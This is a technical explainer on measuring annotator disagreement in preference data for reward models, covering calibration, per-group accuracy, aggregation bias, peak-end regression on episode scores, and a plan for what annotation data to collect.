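*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a correction that uses each annotator's "primary label", the answer they would give most often if asked repeatedly. Repeating a question to the same annotator gives an estimate of how often they randomly depart from that label. For example, if a person's two answers differ 18% of the time, each answer has about a 10% chance of being a departure, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The method removes the estimated random error and then compares the model's decision with every annotator's primary label.

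On a well-known task in which models identify toxic comments, reported AUROC was as high as 0.95, but even a perfect predictor of the aggregated labels would score only 0.73 after the correction. Scores for object recognition barely changed, as expected when people mostly agree on the answer.

How developers average accuracy over annotators also matters. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) calculates a score for each annotator before averaging, so that annotators who labeled more don't count for more. If each of the 70 had labeled ten times as many comparisons as each of the 30, a model that chose A would match 70% of all votes, but its accuracy would be 52% with annotators weighted equally.

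Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a model is, so developers also check calibration, which is whether responses predicted to win 60% of the time win about that often. A model that predicts 0.517 for A is perfectly calibrated on the pooled votes, but it underestimates support for A by 21 points in the group of 70 and overestimates it by 50 points in the group of 30. Reporting the average difference between votes and predictions for each group reveals these errors.

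Testing calibration against majority labels makes the problem worse, because a model that was 99% sure of the majority's choice would score better than one that predicted the true vote share. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) recommends scores that compare predictions with the full distribution of votes. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. In Fang and colleagues' experiments on MultiPref, training on majority labels instead of vote shares raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 75.9% but worsened the Brier score on the PPE-P benchmark from 0.236 to 0.295.

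A low score for one group may mean that its members have unusual preferences, got harder prompts or tend to answer at random. Repeat answers to the same prompts help identify random answering, because no model can reliably predict the votes of people whose answers change each time. Scores for individual annotators also need enough votes, since an accuracy based on 20 votes can have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

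A model can predict votes accurately without having learned the mean reward. In the 70/30 population, B has the higher mean reward, but a model that chooses B matches only 48% of votes, while a model that chooses A matches 52%. Selecting the more accurate model would therefore preserve the bias. A more direct test is to fit a reward for each group, average these rewards in proportion to the groups' sizes, and compare the average with the pooled reward. The difference is the aggregation bias, assuming that members of each group share preferences and that the Bradley-Terry model holds.

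### Comparing episodes with their moments

When annotators judge whole episodes, a developer can have people score every moment in a random subsample and fit

episode score = c₀ + c₁ × mean + c₂ × peak + c₃ × end + c₄ × length + c₅ × (mean × length) + error

The last term before the error is the sum of the moment scores, which has to be included because annotators who add up the moments don't respond to mean and length separately. In large samples, these annotators would have c₅ = 1 and the other coefficients at zero. Annotators who average the peak and the end would have c₂ = c₃ = 0.5. The peak should be the worst moment for some tasks and the best for others, so both are worth trying.

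The peak-end rule has strong support for some experiences and little for others, so the developer shouldn't assume in advance whether it applies. But it can be hard to tell the rules apart with the regression, because a conversation with a high average usually has a good peak and a good ending too. Suppose the other terms explain 80% of the variation in the ending and the whole regression explains half the variation in episode scores. With 200 episodes, the ending's standardized coefficient would have a standard error of about 0.11, so an effect of 0.2 would be hard to detect. Adding episodes with a good peak and a poor ending would help more than adding typical ones.

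Random errors in the moment scores also inflate the peak. If ten moments are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 1.5 too high on average. With 20 moments it will be about 1.9 too high, so a longer sequence can appear to have a higher peak. Averaging several people's scores for each moment reduces this error.

Annotators should judge the whole episode before they score its moments, since the scoring might change their overall opinion. The developer should also check that the conclusion still holds under a plausible recoding of the rating scale.

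### What to collect

| Test | Data needed | Statistic | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat answers | Pairs judged twice by the same people and also by others | Self-agreement minus agreement between annotators | Lasting mistakes and remembered answers look like lasting preferences |
| Predictable disagreement | Several votes on some pairs | r², or AUROC for split pairs | Close calls also split votes |
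| Refitting | Varied pairs, ideally three or more responses per prompt | Change in fitted rewards or ranking | Can't detect a reversal on an isolated pair |
| Accuracy and calibration | Held-out votes with annotator or group identifiers | Accuracy and average prediction error for each group | The most accurate model may not follow the mean reward |
| Episodes and moments | Some episodes scored both ways | Regression coefficients | Mean, peak and end often rise and fall together |

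A dataset of 10,000 comparisons could support all five tests at moderate extra cost. For every vote, the developer should record a pseudonymous annotator identifier, the time, and the order in which the responses appeared. The developer should also keep all the votes, including those that quality filters would remove. HelpSteer2's original public release left out samples with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues needed help from the dataset's creators to study them.

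About 200 of the pairs should go to five annotators each instead of one, which adds 800 votes. Assigning these pairs to annotators at random keeps differences between annotators separate from differences between prompts. Some of the pairs should come from prompts with three or more responses, which the refitting test requires.

The repeated questions should come from this shared set, so that both agreement figures use the same pairs. Repeating half of the set's 1,000 votes adds 500 more. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving at least 20 other items before a repeat, preferably in a different session, and estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but even with 20, one person's self-agreement has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too imprecise to justify excluding any but the most erratic annotators.

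*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that calculates both kinds of agreement from such data. The software can also combine them into one reliability score per annotator, but a consistent person with unusual views would then score lower than an equally consistent person who agrees with everyone. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement should set the score's weighting so that only self-agreement counts.

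For datasets with long conversations, scoring each turn of 200 ten-turn conversations adds 2,000 short ratings. This is the most expensive part of the plan, and a developer who trains only on single responses can skip it. Rater identifiers cost almost nothing, but the developer has to record them from the start because it's usually impossible to work out later who cast an anonymous vote.
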